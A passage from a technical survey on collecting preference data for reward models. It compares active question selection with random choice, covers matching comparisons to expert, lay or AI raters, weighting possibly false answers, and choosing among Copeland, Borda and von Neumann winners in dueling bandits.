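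Lin and colleagues also tested the earlier method on which Oh and colleagues based their active rule. It did well with Gemma-2B but worse than random choice with Llama-2-7B. One probable reason is that pairs with a large difference in scores become less useful as training progresses. Early on, the model's scores are unreliable, so it may be confidently wrong about such a pair, and the feedback corrects it. Later, it is usually right about these pairs and learns little from confirmation. Both studies found this kind of rule unreliable, so they conflict less than their titles suggest.

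### A better learner with random questions

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) tested active choice on 12 simulated control tasks, such as walking, twirling a pen and navigating a maze. They trained small reward models on 60 comparisons chosen from a pool of 150,000. A simulated rater judged the comparisons and was wrong 5% to 15% of the time.

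The InfoGain rule picks the question whose answer should reveal the most about which reward model is correct. Suppose half of the plausible reward models give option A a 90% chance of winning and the other half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has one bit of uncertainty, but each model's prediction has only 0.47 bits. The answer should therefore provide the difference, about 0.53 bits, of information about which models are right. If every model predicts 50%, the expected information is zero, so the rule ignores pairs that every model predicts will be near-ties.

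Zhou and Biyik tried InfoGain with five ways of estimating uncertainty. It beat random choice with three of them, most clearly with an ensemble of five separately trained networks. It didn't help with the fourth, and with the fifth, their own method, the improvement was too small to be significant. Their method estimates the reward model's parameters and the uncertainty about them, and updates both estimates after each answer. To make this practical, it adjusts the network along only 200 directions.

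Their reported differences make it possible to compare the effect of choosing questions with the effect of learning better from the answers. The scores below measure how quickly and how well the reward model learned to predict held-out answers, relative to an ensemble with random questions:

| Learning method | Random questions | Active questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | 0 | +0.12 |
| Zhou and Biyik's method | +0.16 | +0.17 |

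The better learning method with random questions slightly outperformed the ensemble with carefully chosen ones. Choosing questions carefully for the better method added almost nothing. This supports improving the training method before building a system to select comparisons, at least for small reward models.

InfoGain's advantage also disappeared in two other tests. With comparisons from crowdworkers instead of a simulated rater, active choice did not beat random choice for any of the five methods. Zhou and Biyik think this is because the crowdworkers differed in their preferences, which a single reward model describes badly. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies with the reward models from the main experiment, all the policies performed about equally well.

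### Why the experiments disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Pairs available | Comparisons used | Who answered | Active choice against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | New clips | 700 or 5,500 | Simulated rater | Better on about three quarters of tasks |
| Gleave and Irving | Fixed set | 4,096 | People | No significant difference |
| Lin and colleagues | New answers | 50 per round | Reward model | Generally better |
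| Oh and colleagues | New answers | About 10,000 | AI judges | Lower win rate in 17 of 27 combinations |
| Zhou and Biyik, main test | Fixed set | 60 | Simulated rater | Better with three of five methods |
| Zhou and Biyik, crowdworkers | Fixed set | 60 | People | Better with none of five methods |

Whether the pairs are newly generated or come from a fixed set doesn't explain the pattern. Gleave and Irving warn that a fixed set may lack the most informative pairs, which would put active choice at a disadvantage. But Oh and colleagues think newly generated answers make random choice stronger, and Zhou and Biyik found gains from active choice with a fixed set in their main test.

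The strength of the language model doesn't explain it either. Oh and colleagues argue that capable models need so little steering that almost any pairs will do. But the Google DeepMind experiment used a 9-billion-parameter model, larger than any of theirs, and its developers attribute the experiment's large savings partly to choosing pairs actively.

Active choice may help more when the budget is small, because a large enough set of random pairs will cover everything worth asking about. That would fit the gains from active choice with 60 comparisons and with rounds of 50. But Gleave and Irving found no gain with 1,024 comparisons, so a fairly small budget isn't enough on its own to make active choice better than random.

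The quality of the selection rule and of its uncertainty estimates is a better explanation. Lin and colleagues changed how they selected pairs while keeping the training and the source of the answers the same. One active rule beat random choice, while another sometimes lost to it. Gleave and Irving showed directly that their uncertainty estimates were poor. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule succeeded with human judgements, but estimating uncertainty was easier in their case because they trained a single scoring layer, for which there is a standard formula.

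The predictability of human answers probably matters too. *On the Relationship between Data Efficiency and Error for Uncertainty Sampling* (Mussmann and Liang, 2018) found that, on ordinary classification tasks, uncertainty sampling saved the most labels when a classifier trained on all the data made few errors. When that error was below 10%, random choice needed at least three times as many labels to do equally well. Gleave and Irving's reward model disagreed with raters on about 38% of held-out comparisons even after training on the full dataset, so we should expect a much smaller saving there.

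Randomness in the answers can't be the whole explanation, because the simulated raters in the Google DeepMind experiments also gave random answers. But a single set of scores determined how likely each of those answers was, while real raters differ in what they value and may apply their standards inconsistently. More comparisons won't make one reward model fit all real raters.

### An experiment that would settle it

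A decisive experiment would have people and a simulated rater judge comparisons under the same conditions. The researchers would start with one language model and have it write new answers throughout training. They would compare random choice with a near-tie rule, a contrast rule and a disagreement rule, using the same training method and number of comparisons for all four. They would then repeat the process with a simulated rater fitted to the human judgments.

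Other raters would judge the final models on randomly chosen prompts. By the formula for a single pair, about 600 comparisons are enough to detect a 55–45 preference between two models. Collecting the training data would take far more rater time. With 5,000 comparisons per rule at five minutes each, one run of all four rules would take about 1,700 hours. Given the collapses that Oh and colleagues observed, even three runs may be too few. The time required probably explains why most researchers use simulated raters or AI judges.

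If an active rule beat random choice with the simulated rater but only matched it with human raters, a developer could learn little about human oversight from the savings reported so far. If it beat random choice with both, the earlier failures would probably be due to poor rules or poor uncertainty estimates, and a developer with expensive raters would have good reason to use active choice.

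## The case for matching comparisons to judges

Under the rules described so far, a developer chooses which two outputs to show and treats every rater's answer the same way. But some judgements are much better than others. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, cite three well-known language model projects in which annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time. A rater who judges recipes carefully may be guessing about contract law, so a developer may gain by choosing who answers as well as what to ask.

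### Experts or a crowd

Suppose a developer has 100 comparisons to label and can afford either 100 answers from experts or 500 from lay raters. One expert could judge each comparison, or five lay raters could judge it and the majority would decide. If each lay rater is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the majority is wrong when at least three of the five are:

10e³(1 − e)² + 5e⁴(1 − e) + e⁵

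If experts are wrong 5% of the time, the expected numbers of wrong labels are:

| Error rate of one lay rater | Majority of five lay raters | One expert |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 2.7 | 5 |
| 45% | 41 | 5 |

For the same money, a majority vote of lay raters is more accurate than one expert when each lay rater is wrong 15% of the time, about as accurate at 19%, and far less accurate at 45%, the error rate on the hard comparisons. Matching one expert on those would take a majority vote of about 270 lay raters and cost 54 times as much.

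Now suppose half the comparisons are easy for lay raters and half are hard. Using only lay raters gives about 22 wrong labels, and using only experts gives 5. Sending the easy half to lay raters and the hard half to experts gives 3.8, but reversing the assignment gives 23. Compared with using only experts, matching saves about one error, while a developer who misjudges which comparisons are hard could add 18.

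The calculation assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them share a misconception, a majority vote makes the error more likely.

### Questions that are easy to answer

Reliability also depends on the question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing them two or more possible motions and asking which they prefer. A popular rule at the time, volume removal, selected the question whose answer would rule out the most candidate reward models. With two motions, this means choosing a pair for which the average prediction is close to 50%. If a robot has learned only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, it might ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1. A correct answer would halve the range, but the person can't see the difference. Bıyık and colleagues proved that showing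 the same motion twice gets the highest possible score under this rule.

They proposed InfoGain instead, the rule that Zhou and Biyik later tested on control tasks. It scores each question by the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's expected uncertainty when answering. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the person finds easy to give, and a question comparing two identical motions scores zero.

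Choosing one question at a time in this way is nearly as good as planning the whole sequence. If the robot asks three times as many questions as the best possible sequence contains, it is guaranteed at least 95% of that sequence's information. The developer can also set how many bits of information a question must provide to be worth asking, and the robot should stop when no question is expected to provide that much. A series of questions wouldn't be worth asking either, because answers overlap and together can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide alone.

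Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with 15 people on two simulated tasks, driving and tossing objects, and with 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions, half from each rule, in random order. People found InfoGain's questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions. But simulated users gave only slightly fewer wrong answers to InfoGain's questions than to random ones.

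The method relies on a model in which people answer reliably when the options differ greatly in score. It would count a question as easy even if most people answered it confidently and wrongly.

### Choosing the rater

The usual way to describe a rater's reliability is to add a multiplier, β, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(s_A − s_B)))

A rater with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the output with the higher score. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) uses this model to choose among raters. For each rater, the method calculates the expected error in the estimated reward after that rater answers, taking into account the possible answers. It then selects the rater whose answer would leave the lowest expected error.

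A noisier rater is sometimes a better choice than the most reliable one, because the noisier rater's mistakes help show how much better one output is than the other. Perfectly consistent answers show only which output is better.

We can see when this matters by putting β into the information matrix from optimal design. One answer then contributes β²p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the rater picks the better output:

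| β | p, score difference 1 | Information | p, score difference 0.1 | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 52% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.42 | 55% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.28 | 60% | 3.8 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.02 | 69% | 13.7 |

For the clear pair, the rater with β = 2 is about 20 times as informative as the one with β = 8. For the near-tie, the most reliable rater is by far the most informative. In general, the most informative rater for a pair is one who judges it correctly about 92% of the time. A developer training a reward model should therefore send near-ties to the most reliable raters and clear pairs to ordinary ones. Someone who only wants to know which of two outputs is better should prefer the most reliable rater for both kinds of pair.

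Barnett and colleagues tested their method on simulated restaurant recommendations, with 21 raters whose β ranged from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the true preferences more accurately than always asking the most reliable rater or choosing one at random. It asked reliable raters first, to learn which features people liked, and noisier ones later, to learn how much people liked them.

The advantage of using noisy raters depends on knowing exactly how noisy they are. If a developer thinks a careless rater is careful, that rater's mistakes will make pairs with a clear winner look like near-ties.

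Freedman and colleagues give each rater a cost as well as a reliability. At every step, the learner either acts on what it has learned so far or pays a rater for a comparison, and it simulates possible futures to decide which is worth more. In one test, the learner had to recommend conferences to a student and could ask three professors which kinds of paper were most relevant. Over 25 runs on 20 problems, a learner that could choose which professor to ask earned more than one that was assigned a professor at random. The learner with random assignment typically failed to find the best conference.

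This setup strongly favored choosing the rater. One professor answered at random, and another had β = 0.01, which in the main example means preferring the most relevant kind of paper to the least relevant only 52% of the time. Assigning professors at random therefore wasted about two thirds of the questions.

### Choosing the rater and the comparison together

Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, choose both at once and let each rater's reliability vary by topic. Their method extends D-optimal design:

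1. For every available combination of comparison and rater, calculate how much one more answer would increase the determinant of the information matrix.
2. Ask the rater in the best combination.
3. Update the reward model with the answer, using the rater's β for that topic, and repeat.

They proved that, in the long run, this gives the smallest possible region of plausible reward models for a given number of answers. They also gave a cautious way to choose a policy: pick the one whose lowest reward under any plausible model is highest. The chosen policy's loss compared with the best policy shrinks like 1/√T after T comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving it takes about four times as many comparisons.

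The table compares choosing both with choosing only one. The simulation used 1,000 comparisons, chosen one at a time. The other test used PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of language model responses, with a budget of 5,000 comparisons. In that test, each reward model picked the best of two to four responses to each question, and its score is the average rating people had given its picks.

| Chosen actively | Error in simulation | PRISM score, batches of 50 | PRISM score, batches of 100 |
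|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison and rater | 1.25 | 69.7 | 69.8 |
| Comparison only | 1.48 | 68.4 | 68.4 |
| Rater only | 2.16 | 69.3 | 69.1 |
| Neither | 3.30 | 68.7 | 69.3 |

In the simulation, most of the improvement came from choosing the comparison. With human data, choosing only the comparison did worse than random choice, and choosing both the comparison and the judge beat it by just 0.5 to 1.0 points.

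The PRISM test also needed a lot of prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues divided the raters into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics, which makes 308 reliabilities to estimate from existing preferences before active selection could begin. They set the scale by fixing every group's reliability on the first topic at 1. Fixing one group's value would have been enough, and fixing all 14 assumes that the groups are equally reliable on that topic. The model also assumes that everyone wants the same thing, so a group with different values would appear error-prone.

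Moderate errors in the reliabilities may not matter much. Liu and colleagues added random amounts of up to 3 to reliabilities that ranged from 0 to 2, and their method's performance remained stable. But they tested only overestimates, and only in the step that chose the comparisons and raters.

### When some answers are false

Some raters may lie or click without reading. Di, He and Gu (2024), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback*, consider an adversary who sees each pair and the true answer, and can reverse up to C answers. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits, gives each answer a weight when it fits the reward model:

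weight = min(1, α / uncertainty)

The uncertainty is how unsure the model was about the pair's score difference before it received the answer, and α is a threshold. If α is 0.2, an answer about a familiar pair with an uncertainty of 0.1 gets full weight, while an answer about an unfamiliar pair with an uncertainty of 0.8 gets a quarter of full weight. The rule limits the influence of each answer about unfamiliar pairs because a false answer does the most damage where there are few others to outweigh it.

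This weighting doesn't detect lies, because it depends on the pair and not on the answer. An honest answer about an unfamiliar pair loses as much weight as a false one.

Di and colleagues proved that regret after T comparisons grows no faster than

(d√T + dC) / κ

up to logarithmic factors. Here d is the number of features and κ is a lower limit on how steeply win probabilities rise with score differences. They also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case. With 10,000 comparisons, √T is 100, so 100 false answers, or 1% of the total, are enough to double the bound. At 10%, the term for false answers is ten times the other one. If the share of false answers stays constant, the bound grows in proportion to the number of comparisons, and the learner may never stop losing. The guarantee is therefore useful against a few bad answers but not against a steady proportion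 of them.

The developer also has to set a tolerance for false answers in advance. If the number of false answers exceeds it, regret can again grow in proportion to T. A high tolerance is safer but weakens the guarantee when most answers are honest.

Most raters aren't adversaries, and many improve with practice. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, assume that a rater's error in judging the difference between two options shrinks over time. At comparison t, the error is at most a constant times t^(ρ−1), where ρ is between 0 and 1. They prove that worst-case regret after T comparisons grows at least as fast as d times the larger of √T and T^ρ, and they give an algorithm that nearly matches this bound.

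If ρ is 0.5 or less, the errors fade quickly enough not to change the growth rate. If ρ is 0.75, the limit on the error falls to a tenth of its initial value by the 10,000th comparison, but T^ρ is then 1,000, while √T is only 100. The lower bound has the same form as earlier lower bounds for arbitrary false answers. Cheng and colleagues take this as a hint that fading errors are no easier to learn from than arbitrary ones, though the earlier results rest on different assumptions about the options and their scores.

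### A second answer or a new comparison

A developer who doubts an answer can pay for another one, but that leaves less money for new comparisons. *ActiveLab* (Goh and Mueller, 2023) scores both options on the same scale. For each case, it estimates the chance that the current best label is right by averaging the model's prediction, the estimates implied by any raters' answers, and a neutral guess, which is 50% when there are two possible labels. The developer then buys the next answer for the case with the lowest average.

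Here is an invented example in which all the estimates have equal weight and a typical rater agrees with the consensus 85% of the time:

| Case | Model | Rater | Neutral guess | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers yet, model 70% sure of A | 0.70 | – | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| One answer for A, model 70% sure of A | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| One answer for A, model 90% sure of B | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

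The next answer should go to the third case, where the rater and the model disagree, and then to the new one. On image and tabular data, Goh and Mueller's method trained more accurate classifiers with far fewer labels than various other active learning methods.

The full method gives more weight to raters who often agree with others on the same cases. This requires no outside source of truth, but it would give little weight to one expert among many careless raters.

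### Dividing the work between people and AI judges

AI judges are much cheaper than people, but they can be biased. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) combines a cheap rater with an expensive one to estimate an average, such as how often people prefer one model to another. The AI judge rates every case, and people also rate a random share of them. The method then uses the differences between the two sets of ratings to correct the AI judge's average. This correction removes the bias on average, but it is noisy if the AI judge is often wrong.

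The best share for people to check is

p = √((AI cost / human cost) × E / (V − E))

Here V is the variance of the human ratings, and E is the AI judge's mean squared error in predicting them. If E is close to or larger than V, people should rate everything.

Suppose an AI rating costs 1% as much as a human one, people are split evenly overall between the two models, and the AI judge's stated confidence matches its actual rate of agreement with people. The formula gives:

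| Agreement with people | Share people check | Saving compared with human ratings alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 54% |
| 80% | 13% | 26% |
| 70% | 23% | 9% |
| 63% | 37% | 2% |

The last row is roughly at the level of Qwen3-235B, the judge in the ActiveUltraFeedback experiment. At that level, even an almost free AI judge saves hardly anything. Near-ties make high agreement hard to achieve.

If the AI judge is more reliable on some cases than others, the developer can send people the cases where it is likely to be wrong. The best rule makes the chance of a human check proportional to the square root of the AI judge's expected squared error on that case, up to a threshold above which people check every case. Every case keeps some chance of a check, so the correction can remove bias even where the AI judge is confident.

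Angelopoulos and colleagues tested this on comparisons of GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. Their method needed roughly 40% of the budget that the expensive rater alone would need to estimate the win rate to within about 5 percentage points. But both raters were AI models, not people. The expensive rater was the majority of ten judgements by Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap rater was a small Gemma model trained to predict those judgements. The researchers had also tuned the method in advance on comparisons between other models.

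Another test used human labels of whether a system's answers were correct and supported by a source. Tuning the method used the first 200 labels. Combining AI and human ratings again reduced the error, but choosing which cases people should check was little better than picking them at random. The AI judge's estimates of its own uncertainty varied too little and were often wrong. With perfect estimates, choosing the cases would often have helped much more.

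A developer may also have to spread human checks over many tasks, such as summarizing, coding and giving medical advice, without knowing where the AI judge is weak. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, give an algorithm that learns this as it goes. They define a task's difficulty as the variance left in people's answers after making the best use of the AI's predictions. If the difficulties were known, the best number of human labels for each task would be proportional to

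√(importance × difficulty / cost per label)

In Ye and colleagues' survey data, the hardest of 68 questions was ten times as difficult as the easiest, so it should get about 3.2 times as many labels. Since the difficulties are unknown at first, the algorithm uses the highest values that are plausible given the data. Each new label goes to the task where it could reduce the error most per unit of cost, and the answer improves the estimate of that task's difficulty. They proved that the loss from not knowing the difficulties shrinks almost as fast as 1/B², where B is the budget.

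In a simulation with 2,000 labels, the algorithm's measure of total expected error was 3.4% above the best achievable value, compared with 36.4% when every task received the same number of labels. The algorithm needed up to 22.7% fewer human labels than equal allocation to reach the same accuracy. On the survey, which had more than 2,000 respondents, the reduction was at most 4.5%. Equal allocation is therefore a reasonable default unless tasks differ widely in difficulty, importance or cost.

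The survey asked people for their own answers, so Ye and colleagues could treat those answers as the truth. Treating human answers this way is harder to justify when raters judge whether a medical answer is correct. If people and the AI judge made the same mistake on a task, its measured difficulty would be low and it would get few checks.

### Finding out who is reliable

Matching comparisons to judges requires knowing something about who is right, and the answers alone can't fully provide that. If raters split 60–40 on a pair, the outputs may be close in quality or the raters may be careless. Doubling every rater's β and halving every score difference leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

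A developer can tell the two explanations apart by using audited cases, for which it has established the right answer by other means. To find out whether lay raters are wrong 15% or 45% of the time on a topic, the developer could collect one answer on each of 20 audited cases and send the topic to experts if six or more answers are wrong. This rule gives the wrong decision about 6% or 7% of the time. Testing 20 raters separately on ten topics would take 4,000 answers, or about 330 hours at five minutes each. Testing them as a single group would take 200 answers and about 17 hours, but would hide the differences between raters.

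Relying on raters' known expertise takes less work than testing every rater. A developer can reasonably expect a pharmacist to judge answers about drug interactions better than a lay rater. But qualifications don't provide a value for β, and they are weak evidence of how carefully someone works.

Audited cases also need to resemble the comparisons the developer wants judged. The easiest cases to audit have answers that someone can look up or test, and raters may be much more reliable on those than on cases that are hard to check.

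## Which option to look for when none beats all the others

Most of the search methods described earlier assume a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other. When preferences form a cycle, every option loses to at least one other. Hiring better raters doesn't help if the cycle reflects what people prefer. Without a Condorcet winner, the developer has to decide what "best" means before choosing which comparisons to collect.

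### How a majority goes round in a circle

Suppose three raters read three answers to a medical question. One cares most about accuracy, another about brevity and another about tone, so they rank the answers differently:

| Rater | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Each rater's ranking is consistent, but raters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore loses to another by two votes to one, and asking the same raters again would only confirm the cycle.

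Majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a cycle known as the Condorcet paradox. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove that, if there are no exact ties, a reward model can rank every pair of answers as the majority does if and only if the majority's preferences contain no cycle. They also show that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, so a developer looking for cycles only has to check triples.

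Here is an invented cycle with less even margins:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.10 | – | 0.60 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.40 | – |

Raters with consistent rankings could not produce exactly these numbers. In a consistent ranking, at most two of the statements "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" can be true, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.1, so at least one rater in ten would need to have circular preferences, perhaps from judging some pairs on accuracy and others on style.

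### Three definitions of the best option

The Copeland winner is the option that beats the largest number of others. The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the others. The von Neumann winner is a lottery over the options that no single option beats on average, which voting theorists call a maximal lottery. In the invented cycle, they give three different answers:

| Option | Options it beats (Copeland) | Average win rate (Borda) | Share of the lottery (von Neumann) |
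|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.65 | 1/6 |
| B | 1 | 0.35 | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 2/3 |

Copeland gives a three-way tie, Borda picks A, and the von Neumann lottery mostly picks C.

To check the lottery, suppose it faces B every time. It draws A one time in six and wins 90% of those comparisons, draws B one time in six and breaks even, and draws C the rest of the time and wins 40%. Its overall chance is

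1/6 × 0.9 + 1/6 × 0.5 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5

The mixture also wins with probability exactly one half against A and against C. In a cycle of three, each option's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. C gets the largest share because A beats B so heavily. Only B beats C, and a small share of A is enough to make up for those losses.

### The case for the Copeland winner

Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2018), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, look for a Copeland winner because it is a simple extension of the Condorcet winner. At least one Copeland winner always exists, and if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only Copeland winner. A developer who expects a Condorcet winner but isn't sure there is one can therefore look for a Copeland winner, and the answer will be the same if a Condorcet winner exists.

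The rule counts a 51% win the same as a 99% win, so ties are common in small groups and near-ties can decide the result.

The Copeland winner can also change when an option is copied. If a developer adds an exact copy of A to the invented cycle, C beats both copies and becomes the only Copeland winner. A copy of B would make A the winner, and a copy of C would make B the winner. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, consider this a major drawback. This sensitivity matters for language models because a developer who samples many answers to one prompt will often get several with almost the same meaning.

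### The case for the Borda winner

The Borda winner takes the size of each preference into account. In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) imagine people comparing T-shirt designs. One design beats every other 51% of the time, so it is the Condorcet winner. Another beats that design only 49% of the time but always beats the rest, so it is the Borda winner. They argue that the second design should win, since people strongly prefer it to almost every other design and its one loss is narrow. The Borda winner is also less sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities, because it doesn't depend on which side of 50% a near-tie falls.

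But the option with the highest average win rate can still lose to another option by a wide margin. In the earlier four-option example of ruling out losers, A beats B 90% of the time, and A's average win rate is 0.640 to B's 0.633. If B beat C and D 92% of the time instead of 90%, its average would rise to 0.647 and Borda would pick B.

The average also depends on which opponents are in the pool. If the invented cycle contains four copies of C instead of one, and copies tie with each other, every option averages 0.5. With five copies of C, B becomes the Borda winner, even though no rater has changed their opinion of any answer. The Borda winner is therefore easiest to defend when the pool matches the real alternatives, such as the competing products a customer might use instead.

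### The case for the von Neumann winner

Dudík and colleagues introduced the von Neumann winner to dueling bandits. To see why one always exists, imagine a game in which two players each secretly choose an option, at random with any probabilities they like, and a rater picks between the two options. The game treats both players alike, so neither can have an advantage. John von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees that each player has a lottery, the von Neumann winner, that wins at least half the time on average, whatever the opponent does.

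If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Adding a copy of an option doesn't change the other options' chances. If the developer adds a copy of A to the cycle, the two copies split A's one-sixth share.

However, the guarantee covers the lottery and not the option it draws. A company that has to release one model could draw B, which loses to A 90% of the time. Even if it draws C, raters prefer B 60% of the time.

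A lottery suits a language model better, because the model already chooses its answers at random. Nash learning from human feedback, a training method from Google DeepMind, uses this by training two language models, each to produce answers that raters would prefer to the other's. Liu and colleagues proved that this training leads to a single answer if there is a Condorcet winner, and otherwise to a mixture of at least three. Their proof assumes that there are no ties and that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model is negligible.

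The lottery can also exclude options that look good by other standards. In an example from Dudík and colleagues, one of five options beats three of the other four and has the highest average win rate, but it has no share in the lottery because the remaining option beats it 75% of the time.

### When an algorithm expects a winner that doesn't exist

An algorithm that assumes a Condorcet winner can fail in several ways when there isn't one. In the invented cycle, for example, a learner that stops only when one option has beaten all the others will never stop.

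A learner that drops each option once it has clearly lost to another, and stops when one is left, will name a winner largely by chance. It drops B first, after about 10 comparisons with A. Ruling out A takes about 150 comparisons with C, and ruling out C takes about as many with B. Whichever of A and C the learner happens to drop next, it declares the other the winner and may report 95% confidence.

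In a knockout tournament, the winner depends on the order of the matches. If A plays B first, A goes through and probably loses to C. If B plays C first, B probably goes through and loses to A. If C plays A first, B probably wins the tournament.

Experiments show the same problem. Zoghi and colleagues took an algorithm that assumes there is a Condorcet winner and tested it on five search-ranking methods that had none. Its regret kept growing in proportion to the number of comparisons. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) calls the result of running such an algorithm without a Condorcet winner "unpredictable". In the paper's tests on search data, one of these algorithms had the lowest regret when there was a Condorcet winner, but large regret when there wasn't. The paper also introduces an algorithm that looks for a Copeland winner. On 16 ranking methods without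 a Condorcet winner, its regret was less than a third of that of the best earlier Copeland algorithm.

Dropping the assumption that a Condorcet winner exists can require more comparisons even when there is one. Komiyama and colleagues give an example in which option 1 beats each of three others 60% of the time, while those three beat one another in a cycle, 90% of the time. A learner that assumes a Condorcet winner can rule out the three because each loses clearly to another of them. The number of comparisons needed to settle a pair grows as 1/gap², where the gap is the win rate's distance from 50%. By that measure, ruling out the three takes about 19 units, each worth about 1.5 comparisons at a 5% chance of error. A learner looking for the Copeland winner also has to compare option 1 with its rivals many times, and confirming all three of its wins takes 300 units.

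### What each winner costs to find

Learning an option's Borda score takes only a simple procedure. The learner compares the option with a randomly chosen opponent, records a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and repeats. The average converges on the Borda score, so finding the Borda winner becomes an ordinary bandit problem. The number of comparisons is proportional to

ln(1/d) × (the sum of 1/score gap² over the Borda winner's rivals)

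up to logarithmic factors. Here the score gap is the difference between the winner's average win rate and the rival's. Jamieson and colleagues proved that, without further assumptions about the preferences, no reliable method can do much better.

If every rival is 0.1 behind the winner, measuring each option with a 5% chance of error takes about 300 comparisons, so 100 options take about 30,000 and 1,000 options take about 300,000. These figures leave out the extra comparisons needed to keep the total chance of error low across many options.

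Which winner is cheaper to find depends on the preferences. Suppose A beats B, C and D 51% of the time, while B beats C and D 90% of the time. A is the Condorcet winner, but its average is only 0.51, while B's is 0.763. To confirm A, the learner has to establish that it beats B, because B loses to nothing else. In the four-option example from earlier, the near-tie is between the two averages instead. The table shows the most expensive step for Borda and the main cost for Condorcet, in units of 1/gap²:

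| Preferences | Condorcet winner | Cost | Borda winner | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins narrowly, B wins heavily | A | 10,000 | B | 16 |
| Earlier four-option example | A | 19 | A | 22,500 |

A Borda unit takes about four times as many comparisons, because the learner has to measure two averages and subtract one from the other. At a 5% chance of error, separating A from B by their averages takes about 93 comparisons in the first case, while confirming that A beats B takes about 15,000. In the second case, separating them by their averages takes about 135,000.

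Finding the Copeland winner would take at least about 10,000 units in the earlier four-option example, even though it is also the Condorcet winner. B has two clear wins and A has only one, so the learner has to check that A doesn't lose both of its near-ties.

### Why counting wins can be expensive

Losing once rules an option out as the Condorcet winner, but not as the Copeland winner. If the Copeland winner loses to L others, the learner has to find L + 1 losses before it can rule out a rival. Bengs, Haddenhorst and Hüllermeier (2023), in *Identifying Copeland Winners in Dueling Bandits with Indifferences*, proved that any reliable method can need on the order of

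K² × ln(1/d) / gap²

comparisons for K options, where gap is the smallest gap in any pair. This happens when even the best option beats only about half of the others. Nearly every pair can then matter. With 100 options and a gap of 0.1 in each of the 4,950 pairs, settling them all takes about 740,000 comparisons, or 62,000 hours at five minutes each.

Finding the Borda winner doesn't always take fewer comparisons. If every win probability is either 0.6 or 0.4, an option's average depends only on how many others it beats. Beating one more of 99 opponents raises the average by about 0.002, so separating two options that differ by one win takes about 245,000 units with random opponents. The number of comparisons needed to find the Borda winner grows in proportion to the number of options only if the gaps between averages don't shrink as options are added.

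Bengs and colleagues also let raters say that two options are equally good. An option then scores half a point for each opponent against which a tie is the most likely answer. If preferences are suitably transitive, so that an option that beats B also beats whatever B beats, their method needs only about K log K comparisons for a fixed gap. But transitivity rules out the cycles that made the Copeland winner necessary.

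In practice, the best option may lose to only a few others. Zoghi and colleagues found this in search data, and their algorithm takes advantage of it:

1. For each pair, calculate the most and least favourable win rates that the data allow.
2. Choose an option that could still have the most wins at its most favourable rates.
3. Compare it with an opponent that might beat it but hasn't clearly done so yet, giving preference to opponents that have looked strong against it before.

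Once the learner has found L + 1 strong opponents for each loser, it can concentrate on those comparisons. If L stays small, long-run regret grows in proportion to the number of options rather than its square, although a fixed amount of initial regret still depends on the square.

A Borda learner can also save comparisons by choosing opponents carefully. Suppose the two best options among 100 do equally well against everyone except one opponent, where their win rates differ by 0.2. Finding the difference with random opponents would take about 245,000 units, because only one comparison in 99 involves the opponent that matters. Testing both leaders against each of the other 98 options would take about 4,900 units, before a logarithmic factor for searching so many opponents. Jamieson and colleagues built an algorithm that looks for such opponents without knowing in advance that they exist. They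 found a similar pattern in two search datasets, where results against a small set of opponents were enough to show which of two options had the higher Borda score.

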